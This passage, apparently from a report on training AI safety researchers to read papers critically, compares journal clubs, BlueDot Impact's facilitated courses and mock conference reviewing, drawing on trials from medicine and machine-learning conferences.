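| 12–27 | The most serious flaw and the best rival explanation, then objections and replies | Reviewer, then the others, most junior first |
| 27–37 | What later papers found, or a small demonstration of the method | Archaeologist or hacker |
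| 37–50 | The group ranks the flaws and designs the experiment that would settle the main disagreement | Everyone |
| 50–55 | Which objections matter, and which the group missed | Most experienced member |
| 55–60 | Everyone writes down a new verdict, and the moderator saves both sets | Everyone |

The verdict can be a prediction, such as the chance that the lie detector would score above 70% on unprompted lies. If the answers range from 20% to 85%, the group can start arguing about the gap straight away, because the members at either end must have read the paper differently. If everybody says 60%, the moderator can spend less time on the verdict and more on the experiment.

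The last ten minutes are the easiest to lose when a discussion runs over. But trainees learn only then which of their objections an experienced reader takes seriously, so the moderator should cut the demonstration first.

### What the trials found

Linzer, Brown and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits*, randomly assigned 44 medical interns to a journal club or a series of seminars. The club held about five sessions. Afterwards, 86% of the club group said their reading habits had improved, compared with none of the seminar group. The club group also gained more knowledge of epidemiology and biostatistics. But both groups improved slightly at appraising a test article, with no significant difference between them.

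The trial had only about 22 people in each group, so the researchers could reliably detect only a standardised difference of around 0.85 or more and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The journal club members rated their own reading habits, and they knew that the club was supposed to make them read. The gain in knowledge is more convincing, because the control group received teaching too.

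The best result for appraisal comes from MacRae, Regehr and colleagues (2004), in *Teaching practicing surgeons critical appraisal skills with an Internet-based journal club*. The club gave surgeons a clinical article to appraise, a research methods article, an email discussion, and critiques of the clinical article's medicine and methods. The control group received only the clinical articles. On a validated two-hour test of appraisal, the club group averaged 58% and the control group 50%, a standardised difference of 1.06. If scores follow a bell curve, the average club member scored higher than about 86% of the control group.

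That is a very large effect for a teaching method. However, the control group received neither the methods articles nor the critiques, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from discussion. The surgeons might have learned just as much from reading those materials alone.

A later trial by some of the same researchers suggests that meetings do add something. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, whole surgical training programmes were to receive either packages of this kind over the internet or a standard journal club. McLeod, MacRae and colleagues (2010), in *A Moderated Journal Club Is More Effective than an Internet Journal Club*, found that trainees with the moderated club scored higher on appraisal. The moderator may have taught them more, or trainees working online may have done less of the work, and either would be a reason to hold a meeting.

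Wenke and colleagues tested whether a better format helps. They randomly assigned nine existing clubs, with 126 members, to continue as before or to adopt TREAT, a format that combined 11 features earlier reviews had recommended. These included an academic facilitator, a standard appraisal tool, group appraisal and an invitation to bring food. All the clubs met for an hour a month over six months.

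Scores on the seven appraisal questions of the ACE tool hardly changed, rising from 4.2 to 4.3 in the TREAT group and from 4.3 to 4.4 in the standard group. Guessing would give 3.5. TREAT members were happier with how their clubs were organised, and some said they had become much more critical readers. The trial had no group without a club, so the results don't show whether both formats helped or neither did. Members attended only 3.8 of the six sessions on average, and 46 of the 126 didn't complete both rounds of tests. The ACE tool may also be too crude to detect a modest gain.

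Lizarondo and colleagues studied a club much like TREAT, also with six monthly sessions, but got a very different result. Their 93 participants' average score on an adapted Fresno test rose from about 26 to 59. But the study had no comparison group, and participants took the same kind of test twice. The choice of test probably matters too, since gains in the Croatian class were also much larger on the Fresno test than on the ACE tool.

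### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have tried several times to combine these studies, with mixed conclusions. Coomarasamy and Khan (2004) reviewed 23 studies in *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?* and concluded that standalone courses improve only knowledge, while teaching built into clinical work also improves skills, attitudes and behaviour. Harris and colleagues (2011) reviewed 18 studies of journal clubs and found the clubs' effectiveness unclear. Horsley, Hyde and colleagues (2011) found only three randomised trials for *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, their review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd (2020) used meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, in *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals*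 and still found the evidence insufficient.

This is partly because of what the studies measured. According to Ismail and colleagues' summary of Harris's review, all seven studies that looked at confidence in appraisal found an improvement, compared with five of the seven that looked at appraisal test scores and five of the 11 that looked at reading behaviour. Sixteen of the 18 studies used self-reports, and only four used validated tests. In the Pakistani club, 23 of 27 current and former trainees said they had acquired appraisal skills, but nobody tested them. Akhund and Kadir counted the club as effective because it had lasted more than two years and more than half the trainees attended, which suggests that it was popular but doesn't show that trainees learned to appraise papers.

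Knowledge and skill are also easy to confuse. Coomarasamy and Khan, for example, count understanding the term "number needed to treat" (how many patients must receive a treatment for one to benefit) as knowledge, and calculating the number correctly as skill. By that standard, a trainee who correctly calculated a margin of error for the lie detector's 94% would have shown skill, even without asking what the probe was detecting.

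The reviewers also drew on different studies. Harris's group excluded clubs that met over the internet, which rules out MacRae's trial. Coomarasamy and Khan finished searching in April 2004, five months before MacRae's trial appeared. Horsley's group included it, along with Linzer's trial and a trial of a half-day workshop by Taylor, Reeves and colleagues, who randomised 145 doctors, other health staff and managers. Coomarasamy and Khan report that knowledge improved in Taylor's trial but tested skill did not.

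Those three trials had 272 participants, but only 160 contributed results on appraisal skill, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. Subtracting Linzer's 44 interns and Taylor's 145 participants leaves 83 surgeons for MacRae's trial, of whom 55 took the test. The club would look more effective than it was if less committed surgeons were more likely to drop out of it than out of the control group, which had less to do. Horsley and colleagues concluded that brief teaching of this kind "may result in modest gains". According to the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme (2004), an earlier version of their review was based on a single trial, which the reviewers didn't consider enough evidence to encourage more such teaching.

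Of Coomarasamy and Khan's conclusions, the one about integrated teaching would matter most to a safety programme, but it rests on very little evidence. Only two of the studies of integrated teaching they reviewed measured skills. One was a randomised trial in which librarians taught doctors to frame questions and search the literature during ward rounds, which is a different skill from judging the papers they find. The other used self-ratings and had no control group. The review also lists no skill result for Linzer's trial, although the interns appraised a test article. It records no change in their reading behaviour, although Linzer's group reported a large one.

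The studies don't show that doctors become better at judging evidence through integration. It may still be a good idea, because doctors who need an answer for a patient that afternoon have a reason to care whether the evidence is sound.

### What carries over to machine learning

A programme would need few resources to copy MacRae's package. The organiser would pair each paper with a short reading on one problem of method, such as data leakage or the choice of baselines. The lie-detector paper, for example, could go with a reading on how a classifier picks up clues unrelated to its task. Once members had sent in their notes, an experienced researcher would give them a critique to compare with their own. No one has tested this in machine learning, and it is unclear which part of the package helped the surgeons, so dropping the critiques and keeping only the reading would be unwise.

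A research team can also tie its journal club to real decisions more easily than a hospital can. A team considering the probe for its next project can discuss the paper in the week it has to decide, and record what it chose.

Members of a safety journal club may progress more slowly from one session to the next than members of a medical one. Many medical papers follow one of a few standard designs, so a club can use the same appraisal questions on each randomised trial it reads. A safety group might read about probes one week, a survey of forecasters the next, and then a forum post with no data. This is another reason to stay with one theme for several weeks.

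A weekly club can also give fellows more practice. In ten weeks, a fellow could attend ten sessions, twice as many as Linzer's interns had and more than two and a half times as many as the average TREAT participant attended. That might be enough to produce a gain that those trials couldn't, but if eight people each read for two hours and meet for one, every session takes 24 hours of their combined time. A group that mostly wants to hear about new papers can save much of that time by having one person read each paper properly and give the others a ten-minute summary.

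## Facilitated reading-and-discussion courses

Cohort courses are for people who don't yet know enough about a field to argue over a single paper, and who would therefore get less from a journal club. The organisers choose readings in advance to introduce the field topic by topic, and participants discuss them in small groups, called cohorts, with a trained facilitator. Participants spend much of their effort working out what the readings mean. Whether they also learn to judge the readings depends on the exercises and the facilitator's questions.

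BlueDot Impact has published session plans, interviews with participants and candid reviews of its own courses, so it is the easiest provider to examine.

### How BlueDot's course has changed

BlueDot's technical course descends from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities). Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* sets out the 2022 version, which in several cases assigns a blog post about a paper instead of the paper itself. Blog posts are easier for beginners but may leave out the control experiments that a critical reader would want to check.

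| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 | AI Alignment, March 2024 | Technical AI Safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught part | 8 weeks, the first optional | 7 weekly sessions after an icebreaker | 6 units, in 6 days or 6 weeks |
| Group size | 4 to 6 | 5 to 8 | About 8 |
| Preparation per session | About 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours | 2 to 3 hours |
| Discussion | 1.5 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 2 hours |
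| Project | Several weeks at the end | Final weeks of the course | A separate 30-hour course |

BlueDot Impact (2024) dropped an introductory week on machine learning because participants confused it with the icebreaker held in the same week. It also stopped rearranging groups before the project. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that attendance fell from 74% to 54% when groups were rearranged, and that several facilitators blamed the reshuffle.

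According to BlueDot Impact, the project has since become a separate course with weekly mentoring. Some projects give participants practice in critical reading because they involve checking other people's results, and people who stop after the reading course miss this. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists write-ups that reproduce a study of chatbots' attempts at persuasion and audit a benchmark for flattery.

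BlueDot Impact's 2026 units cover the problem of making AI safe, training safer models, detecting danger, understanding how models work, limiting harm, and starting to contribute. The first unit, *The technical challenge with AI*, has six core resources with an estimated total time of 1 hour 50 minutes. That is about 18 minutes each, enough to get the main idea of a short article but far less than the hour Keshav allows for a second pass through a paper. A programme that wants participants to appraise a reading in the first week would have to cut most of the list.

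### What facilitators do

BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?*, from an earlier version of the programme, describes two weeks of facilitator training before the course. Each week had two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion. The training taught facilitation skills rather than AI safety. BlueDot now promises participants an AI safety expert in every discussion.

On BlueDot Impact's blog, a doctor who facilitates the biosecurity course explains a personal routine in unusual detail:

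- Two days before each session, the facilitator reminds everyone to prepare and asks which optional topic each person has chosen, so that they don't all choose the same one.
- The facilitator writes out answers to the exercises in advance, because it is easier to challenge people's answers with a worked example to compare them with.
- Anyone who arrives unprepared moves to another session. The doctor used to let such people listen in, but found that this disrupted the group and that they often came unprepared again.
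- After someone has spoken for a minute or two, the facilitator raises a hand, which means they have two more sentences or 30 seconds.

BlueDot can easily move unprepared people to another group because it runs many at once. A research team with one weekly meeting can't, and would do better to set aside reading time during the meeting. MIT AI Alignment's eight-week course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), goes further and assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

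Preparing answers is probably the most useful of these habits for teaching appraisal, provided that the facilitator doesn't treat them as an answer key.

Participants in the June 2024 course told BlueDot Impact that they valued time to think before speaking and facilitators who called on people who had been quiet. They also appreciated being pushed to think critically, for example by a facilitator who asked whether AI companies' claims were true.

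### Recall, agreement and appraisal in one session plan

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) gives facilitators a timed script for every session of the March 2024 course. BlueDot has since replaced it, but it shows that a well-planned discussion can keep everyone busy but include little appraisal.

| Session | What participants do | Minutes | What it practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, interpretability | Summarise two topics from memory, then answer questions on them in pairs and as a group | 50 | Recall and explanation |
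| 5, interpretability | Look for an interesting feature inside a model, or one that Anthropic seems to have misinterpreted, and share it | 14 | Appraisal, for those who choose the second option |
| 2, what AI safety is | Vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", then discuss their differences | 30 | Stating and comparing opinions |
| 3, training on human feedback | Explain to a partner why a chatbot fails in some way, while the partner looks for other explanations | 7 | Appraisal, especially finding rival explanations |
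| 4, supervising powerful models | Discuss how to test ideas for better supervision, and why they might fail | 8 | Appraisal of proposals |

BlueDot's interpretability session is the clearest example. It asks participants to recall three claims from a paper on circuits, the connected parts of a neural network that do a job together, and to explain how some of the terms relate. It doesn't ask which claim has the best evidence or what would count against that claim, though a facilitator could easily do so because the paper presents all three as speculative.

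Later in the session, participants browse features, the simpler parts into which Anthropic had broken a model's activity. Each has a label suggesting what it means. BlueDot recommends looking first at the text on which a feature is most active, but that text is also the most likely to fit the label. If the strongest examples of a "legal language" feature are all contracts but the weaker ones include recipes and football reports, the label is at best incomplete. A facilitator could turn the exercise into critical appraisal by having everyone predict what the weaker examples will contain and then check.

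The voting exercise reveals disagreement, and participants have to explain the beliefs behind their votes. However, BlueDot tells them they don't need much evidence and should vote on gut instinct. That gets people talking quickly, but a facilitator who wants them to appraise the evidence has to then ask which reading supports each vote and how strongly.

Jones uses critique sparingly because he thought that asking participants how to improve a proposal led to more productive discussions than asking only why it might be insufficient. This was his impression from recordings and feedback, and a lively discussion isn't necessarily instructive. But a question that asks for a solution can also require critique. To answer "How would you change the lie-detector experiment so that its result would convince you?" well, participants must have noticed the instruction to lie.

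### What discussion improves

*Examining the Effects of Classroom Discussion on Students' Comprehension of Text* (Murphy, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of studies on several structured ways to discuss a text. Many of the approaches improved comprehension, but few improved critical thinking or reasoning. Getting students to talk more did not always improve their comprehension. Most of the studies involved children aged about nine to twelve, so we can infer little from the effect sizes about adults with technical degrees.

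BlueDot Impact concluded that participants in its June 2024 course picked up knowledge very well, but rated its own work on skills as "okay, but not excellent". It thought the discussions helped critical thinking somewhat, though not very directly, and that deliberate practice could help a lot. It judged this mainly from facilitators' comments and interviews with participants, so it could have overestimated or underestimated the gain.

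Interviewers asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot towards answers that people rate highly, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account, and few could explain how the ratings change the model. Only people who had completed the taught part agreed to an interview, so the average participant probably remembered less.

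*Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) examines whether students learn from discussion or merely copy classmates who seem to know the answer. Undergraduates in a genetics course answered a multiple-choice question alone, discussed it with their neighbours and answered it again. Then, before the teacher had revealed the answer, they worked alone on a second question about the same concept, whose answer was also withheld until afterwards. Their scores rose after the discussion and remained higher on the second question, which copying could not explain. Smith and colleagues concluded that discussion helped even in groups where nobody had known the answer at first.

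Some of BlueDot's participants, however, said pair discussions were less helpful for very technical concepts, when neither person might know the right answer. One difference is that the genetics students had a definite question and a short list of possible answers to argue about, whereas BlueDot's pairs often had to explain a concept from scratch.

A facilitator can use the genetics format to teach appraisal. Participants read a one-page description of the lie-detector experiment and vote on which of four flaws most threatens the claim. They discuss it with a neighbour and vote again. Each person then works alone on another short description with the same flaw in a different form, such as a classifier for angry emails whose training examples all have "complaint" in the subject line. Someone who has only memorised "the instruction is in the input" will probably miss the flaw. The exercise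 would take about 20 minutes. The facilitator needs flaws that clearly differ in severity, because the method relies on one answer being best.

### Completion and what happens afterwards

BlueDot retains participants remarkably well for a free online course. Jones reports that 74% of participants attended the last taught session in March 2024, although a later BlueDot review gives 71%. In June 2024, after BlueDot added a session, the figure was 67%. Half of the June participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March. BlueDot rated 56% of the June projects as high quality, so 28% of all June participants produced a high-quality project.

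Jones compares the attendance figures with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. The comparison favours BlueDot, because many online courses accept anyone who signs up, while BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in groups where others will notice if they are absent. AI Safety Collab (2025), which helps local groups run similar courses, reports 63% completion in a notice meant to recruit organisers.

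BlueDot Impact gives no completion rate on the page for its current technical course, but says there that hundreds of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Getting people into this work may be the outcome that matters most to BlueDot, but a course can do that through contacts and motivation without improving how they read. None of BlueDot's 2024 reviews includes a scored test of how well participants appraised papers before and after the course.

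### Whether a curated list teaches criticism

A course could teach a community's opinions better than it teaches participants to question them if the people who choose the readings and the facilitator all worry about advanced AI. Participants would learn which arguments the community respects and which objections it considers answered, and might mistake this knowledge for the ability to judge the arguments themselves.

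Some of BlueDot's own material supports the objection. BlueDot aims to give participants motivation, skills and context, and in its June 2024 review it counts it as a failure if they don't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. A participant who understood the argument and rejected it might not count as a failure, but the review doesn't explain how BlueDot would distinguish that participant from one who hadn't understood. Jones also noticed that participants in the voting exercises agreed with each other too much, though they may have agreed before they applied rather than because of the course. Almost all the titles in the first unit of the 2026 course are about how AI could go wrong, and none suggests a reading that argues against worrying.

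BlueDot Impact can reply that every introduction has to be selective, and that it told applicants to its *AI Alignment Course* that the course focused mainly on catastrophic risks and did not cover every concern about AI. This is a fair answer to a charge of hidden bias, but it does not address the worry that participants get too little practice at disagreeing.

BlueDot Impact has also assigned readings that disagree with each other. In an advanced unit, *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, participants read "AGI ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Comparing them is good practice because Christiano accepts some of Yudkowsky's arguments and rejects others. But both men take the risk very seriously, so a participant who reads only these two will learn to argue about how likely a catastrophe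 is and how to prevent one, and may never meet a good case that the whole approach is mistaken.

A course's discussion questions can be more critical than its readings. Ngo asked, for example, for the most plausible ways the claim that we will eventually build AGI with transformative effects could be false, and how likely each was. He also compared AGI to the arrival of aliens with far better technology, pointed out where the analogy fails, and asked how persuasive people found the argument. These are good appraisal prompts, but Ngo offered them for reference during discussion, so some groups may have skipped them.

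In BlueDot's interviews, as many participants complained that the 2024 course gave too much attention to long-term risks as complained that it gave too little. This shows some independence, but people who found the course badly one-sided may have left before the interviews. The facilitator who questioned companies' claims is also only partly reassuring, because a group that already worries about AI can more easily doubt a company's safety claims than the case for worrying.

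An organiser who shares these concerns can change the course without asking permission. BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)* (2026) lets outside groups adapt its reading lists, exercises and discussion documents if they give credit and use a different name. The simplest change would be to replace one reading in each unit with the strongest critique the organiser can find, and have the participants who find it least convincing present its argument.

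A planted-flaw test could show whether the course makes people one-sided. Before the course, the organiser writes two versions of a short paper with the same method and the same eight flaws but opposite results, one alarming and one reassuring. Each participant gets one version at random. If those who read the reassuring version find four flaws and those who read the alarming one find only two, the conclusion is affecting how hard they look. Repeating the test after the course with a new pair of papers would show whether the gap had grown. The flaws have to damage both conclusions about equally. This rules out the flaw in the lie-detector paper, because a probe that detects the instruction could explain a high score but not a low one. Dropping inconvenient answers after seeing the results would be a suitable flaw, because researchers can do that to reach either conclusion.

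## Mock reviewing

A participant in a discussion course can get through a session without committing to a view of the evidence. A mock review makes that harder, because each trainee has to write a full conference-style review, score the paper and justify the score. Several large machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so trainees can compare their reviews with the published ones for the same paper. This gives a programme detailed feedback for free, but the real reviewers often disagree with each other.

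### The exercise

The organiser picks a paper whose reviews are public but which the trainee hasn't seen. NeurIPS and many other conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. In 2021 NeurIPS released the reviews of every accepted paper, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agreed. A trainee who knows this will guess that the paper got in, so the organiser should include some rejected papers. ACL's *Resources* page links to review data from language technology conferences. Since the 2025 release, this data has included some submissions that weren't accepted.

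The most useful papers may be those that NeurIPS reviewed twice in 2021 as an experiment, because the accepted ones have two independent sets of public reviews. The reviews also predate ChatGPT, whereas ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let some of its 2026 reviewers use language models to polish their reviews.

If possible, trainees should read the first submitted version, with the authors' names removed. Authors often fix what reviewers complained about, so a trainee with the final version could spend hours looking for flaws that are no longer there.

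The trainee then fills in a conference review form. The NeurIPS 2021 form has fields for a summary, a main review (covering originality, quality, clarity and significance), comments on limitations and effects on society, a score from 1 to 10, and the reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5. In its 2026 training material, CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, suggests that reviewers start with a summary of two to four sentences in their own words, and reread the paper if they can't write a clear one. CVPR estimates that reading takes one to two hours and writing takes two to three.

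Conferences also judge papers on novelty and interest to attendees, which matter less to a trainee deciding whether to build on a result. A programme should therefore add two boxes to the form, one for whether the evidence supports the central claim and one for what would change that verdict.

Once the review is finished, the trainee reads the real reviews, but not yet the authors' reply, and sorts the criticisms.

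| Who made the criticism | What the trainee does next |
|---|---|
| The trainee and a real reviewer | Compares how serious each of them thought it was |
| Only the trainee | Checks it against the paper, then asks an experienced researcher whether it is valid |
| Only a real reviewer | Finds the passage that should have prompted it, and decides whether the reviewer was right |
| Real reviewers who contradict each other | Picks a side and writes down the evidence for it |

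The authors' reply comes last, and is most useful when it contains new results. Suppose a reviewer of the invented lie-detector paper objects that the probe may be detecting the instruction to lie. The authors reply that they have tested it on 100 new answers, half of them lies that nobody asked for, and that it got 61 right. The trainee has to work out how this changes the claim. The probe is probably better than guessing, but 61% is so far below the original 94% that most of the earlier result must have come from something other than lying.

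Authors who ignore a criticism don't necessarily accept it. NeurIPS asked authors in its 2021 experiment to answer both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher average score.

Finally, the trainee revises the review and the score, and adds a note on what changed and why. CVPR gives "The rebuttal addresses my concerns, so I increase my score" as an example of a bad justification, because it doesn't explain which concerns were addressed or how. The trainee should keep the first version, since a mentor can learn more from both versions than from the final one alone.

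### Real reviews as an answer key

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees to measure how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, which they had run, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

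| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same figure if both committees had accepted papers at random | 38% | 35% |
| Of the papers one committee accepted, share that the other rejected | About 50% | 51% |
| Of the papers one committee rejected, share that the other accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

These figures make the conference's decision almost useless for marking a trainee. In 2021 the two committees agreed on 77% of the papers. They accepted about 23% on average, so a trainee who rejected every paper unread would also have agreed with a committee about 77% of the time. For 2014, both agreement rates were 74%.

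Scores are only a little better. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score on the ten-point scale as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. Under the model, a trainee who is as good as a typical reviewer would give a score that typically differs from the average of three real reviewers by about 1.4 points, so a trainee who gives a 5 to a paper that averaged 6.5 has no reason to worry about that gap.

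The reasons for the disagreements are more useful to a teacher. For papers on which the 2021 committees had split, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other had been right. Some committees had disagreed about how much a limitation mattered. In other cases, one had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

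NeurIPS rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, even though one committee had accepted them. That committee had also picked one of them for a spotlight, which few accepted papers receive. So a trainee who finds a serious flaw that no real reviewer mentioned may well be right, and someone who knows the subject should check.

Real reviewers may be more reliable on weak papers than on strong ones. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But citations measure attention more than correctness, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

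The real reviews therefore work best as a list of criticisms to check, and a planted-flaw test measures progress better than they do.

### Trials of reviewer training

No published trial seems to have tested this exercise, but several have tested other ways of training reviewers, almost all of them in medicine. In the largest, the *BMJ* trial, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package based on the same materials, or no training. Everyone reviewed three papers with planted errors, the first before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months after the second.

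On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. The self-taught group's reviews averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.56 for the control group's. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor, and even this gain was smaller than that. By the third paper there was no significant difference in quality, partly because the control group had improved a little without any training.

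Training affected recommendations more than it affected the reviews themselves. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. All three papers were bad enough that rejection was the right answer, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at recognising a bad paper or just more willing to reject.

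Reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found that training didn't improve the quality of reviews. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) covers ten randomised trials and concludes that training may lead to little or no improvement. Emails reminding reviewers to check reporting checklists also had little or no effect on how completely papers were reported. That result is weaker than COBPeer's, but reviewers can ignore an email more easily than a tool that takes them through each item.

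Cochrane reports that training slightly increased the number of errors reviewers found, from 2.7 to 3.25 out of nine, based on one trial with 418 reviewers. These numbers match the third paper in the *BMJ* trial. If they come from that paper, the trained reviewers as a whole may have kept an advantage of about half an error after six months. Schroter and colleagues found no reliable difference at that point, but they compared each trained group with the control group separately and adjusted for earlier scores.

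A programme might hope that mentoring would work better than a workshop. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tested mentoring at an emergency-medicine journal. They randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the journal's usual written materials or those materials plus a mentor, a senior reviewer from the journal's top 5% who reviewed the same paper. The mentored reviewers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over their first three reviews.

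Editors rated the two groups' reviews almost identically, at 3.5 out of 5 for the 24 mentored reviewers and 3.4 for the 22 in the control group. With so few people, the true difference could have been anywhere from 0.4 points in the control group's favour to 0.6 in the mentored group's, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though it makes a large one unlikely. The mentors had no training in mentoring, and nobody recorded what they talked about.

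After each decision, the journal sent all its reviewers, including the control group, the other reviews of the same paper and the editor's letter to the authors. This is much like the comparison step in the exercise. Neither group's ratings rose over time, but the journal didn't require reviewers to do anything with the other reviews, and some may not have opened them.

Houry and colleagues think that reviewers need prompt, detailed feedback and a chance to practise again soon afterwards, and that journals can't provide this. In a training programme, a trainee could finish a review in the morning, compare it with the real reviews after lunch and revise it the same day. That would correct an obvious weakness of the journal's method, but no one has shown that it is enough to make a difference.

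### The ICML novice-reviewer experiment

The best-known positive result comes from machine learning, in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). Before ICML 2020, the researchers recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading American universities. They collected 19 anonymised papers with no public reviews for participants to look up, and assigned one to each of 187 people, 134 of whom handed in a practice review.

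The researchers ignored the scores and judged the text of each review, with help from the papers' authors when they could get it. They invited the 52 people whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them to review for the conference itself, and all accepted. The newcomers had a senior researcher to ask for help, examples of how to lead a discussion, and extra reminders. Their mentors also told them about common problems in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half the work of one meta-reviewer, who at ICML oversaw the reviews of about 20 papers.

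Meta-reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were the newcomers, rated about three-quarters of the reviews on a scale from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations). The newcomers averaged 2.26, and the conference's ordinary reviewers averaged 2.08. The newcomers also updated their reviews more often after the authors' reply, in 61% of cases compared with 43%.

The 0.18-point gap at ICML doesn't show that practice or mentoring made anyone better, because the researchers kept only the best 39% of the people who sent in a practice review. Suppose the 134 participants were on average as good as ordinary ICML reviewers, and the quality of their practice reviews followed a bell curve. The best 39% would then have scored about one standard deviation above the group's average. If the quality of practice reviews correlated at 0.35 with that of later ones, the chosen people would write later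 reviews about 0.35 standard deviations better than average even if they had learned nothing. The gap at ICML was about that large, at roughly a third of a standard deviation.

Motivation could also explain the gap. The participants had volunteered for extra work to win a place as a reviewer, and they may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to do well. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 in which first-time reviewers seemed to write better reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before, perhaps because they tried harder. The newcomers at ICML also reviewed fewer papers, an average of three each compared with 5.4 for the ordinary reviewers, and their papers matched their interests better.

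Everyone in the newcomer group had volunteered, passed the selection and received mentoring, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. To test mentoring, the researchers would have had to choose their 52 people and then offer mentoring to a random half. To test whether writing a practice review teaches anything, they would have had to randomly assign some volunteers not to write one.

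The experiment shows that people with little experience can write reviews that senior researchers value. Only 37% of the 52 practice reviewers had reviewed before, and only 12% met the conference's usual requirements for people who volunteer to review. Several authors said the practice reviewers had found errors or important typos in their papers.

A safety programme could copy that part by asking former participants for unpublished drafts. Trainees would have no public reviews to look up, and the authors would have a good reason to comment on the reviews. Authors aren't neutral judges, but they know the technical details, and Stelmakh's team found that the authors' ratings agreed well with its own.

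### Training and mentoring at conferences

Machine-learning conferences need more reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several conferences on language technology, received 17,087 submissions in May 2026, up from 10,518 in January, while its pool of reviewers grew only from 8,633 to 10,636. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission must now come with a qualified reviewer or be entered in a lottery. The policy also proposes to match newcomers with mentors and to let experienced secondary reviewers become fully qualified.

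Other schemes already pair newcomers with mentors. ML4H, a conference on machine learning in health, runs a *reviewer mentorship* programme in which mentors comment on draft reviews and mentees revise them. According to its *2025 Sign-up Form*, each mentee takes two to five papers.

For its 2022 conference, ICLR gave about 300 newcomers one paper each and had 30 mentors comment on their draft reviews. The mentors admitted 220 of them as regular reviewers, and more than 93% of the newcomers who answered a survey found the programme useful. But the mentors didn't have to read the papers, so they could tell a newcomer that a comment was rude or vague but couldn't reliably tell whether it was true. A safety programme that copies this scheme should have mentors read at least the sections that the review criticises.

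CVPR's free training material gives examples of bad comments with better versions. "This has been done before" is a bad comment unless the reviewer names the earlier work and explains how it relates to the paper. Trainees could use the examples to edit their own drafts.

A mentor who is reviewing a paper for a conference shouldn't simply pass it to a trainee, because submissions are confidential. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* still allowed reviewers to mentor a subreviewer. A trainee who has written a few mock reviews could ask whether the conference has a similar arrangement. Mock reviews should come first, because a bad review of a real submission can harm its authors.

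### Harsh reviews and long lists of faults

A mock reviewer can reject a good paper without hurting anyone, and trainees who want to impress a mentor may think a harsh review looks more rigorous. The *BMJ* trial suggests that training may encourage harshness. However, the newcomers at ICML were no harsher than other reviewers. Their initial scores averaged 3.34 out of 6, compared with 3.25 for the others.

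Programmes can discourage harshness by including strong papers and asking trainees for the best argument against their own recommendation. Trainees who reject a paper should have to name the deciding flaw and describe a version they would accept. If no version would satisfy them, they may be objecting to the topic rather than the evidence. They can also check each reason for rejection against ACL Rolling Review's list of weak criticisms, which includes complaints that a method is too simple, that the results aren't surprising, and that the authors could have run one more experiment.

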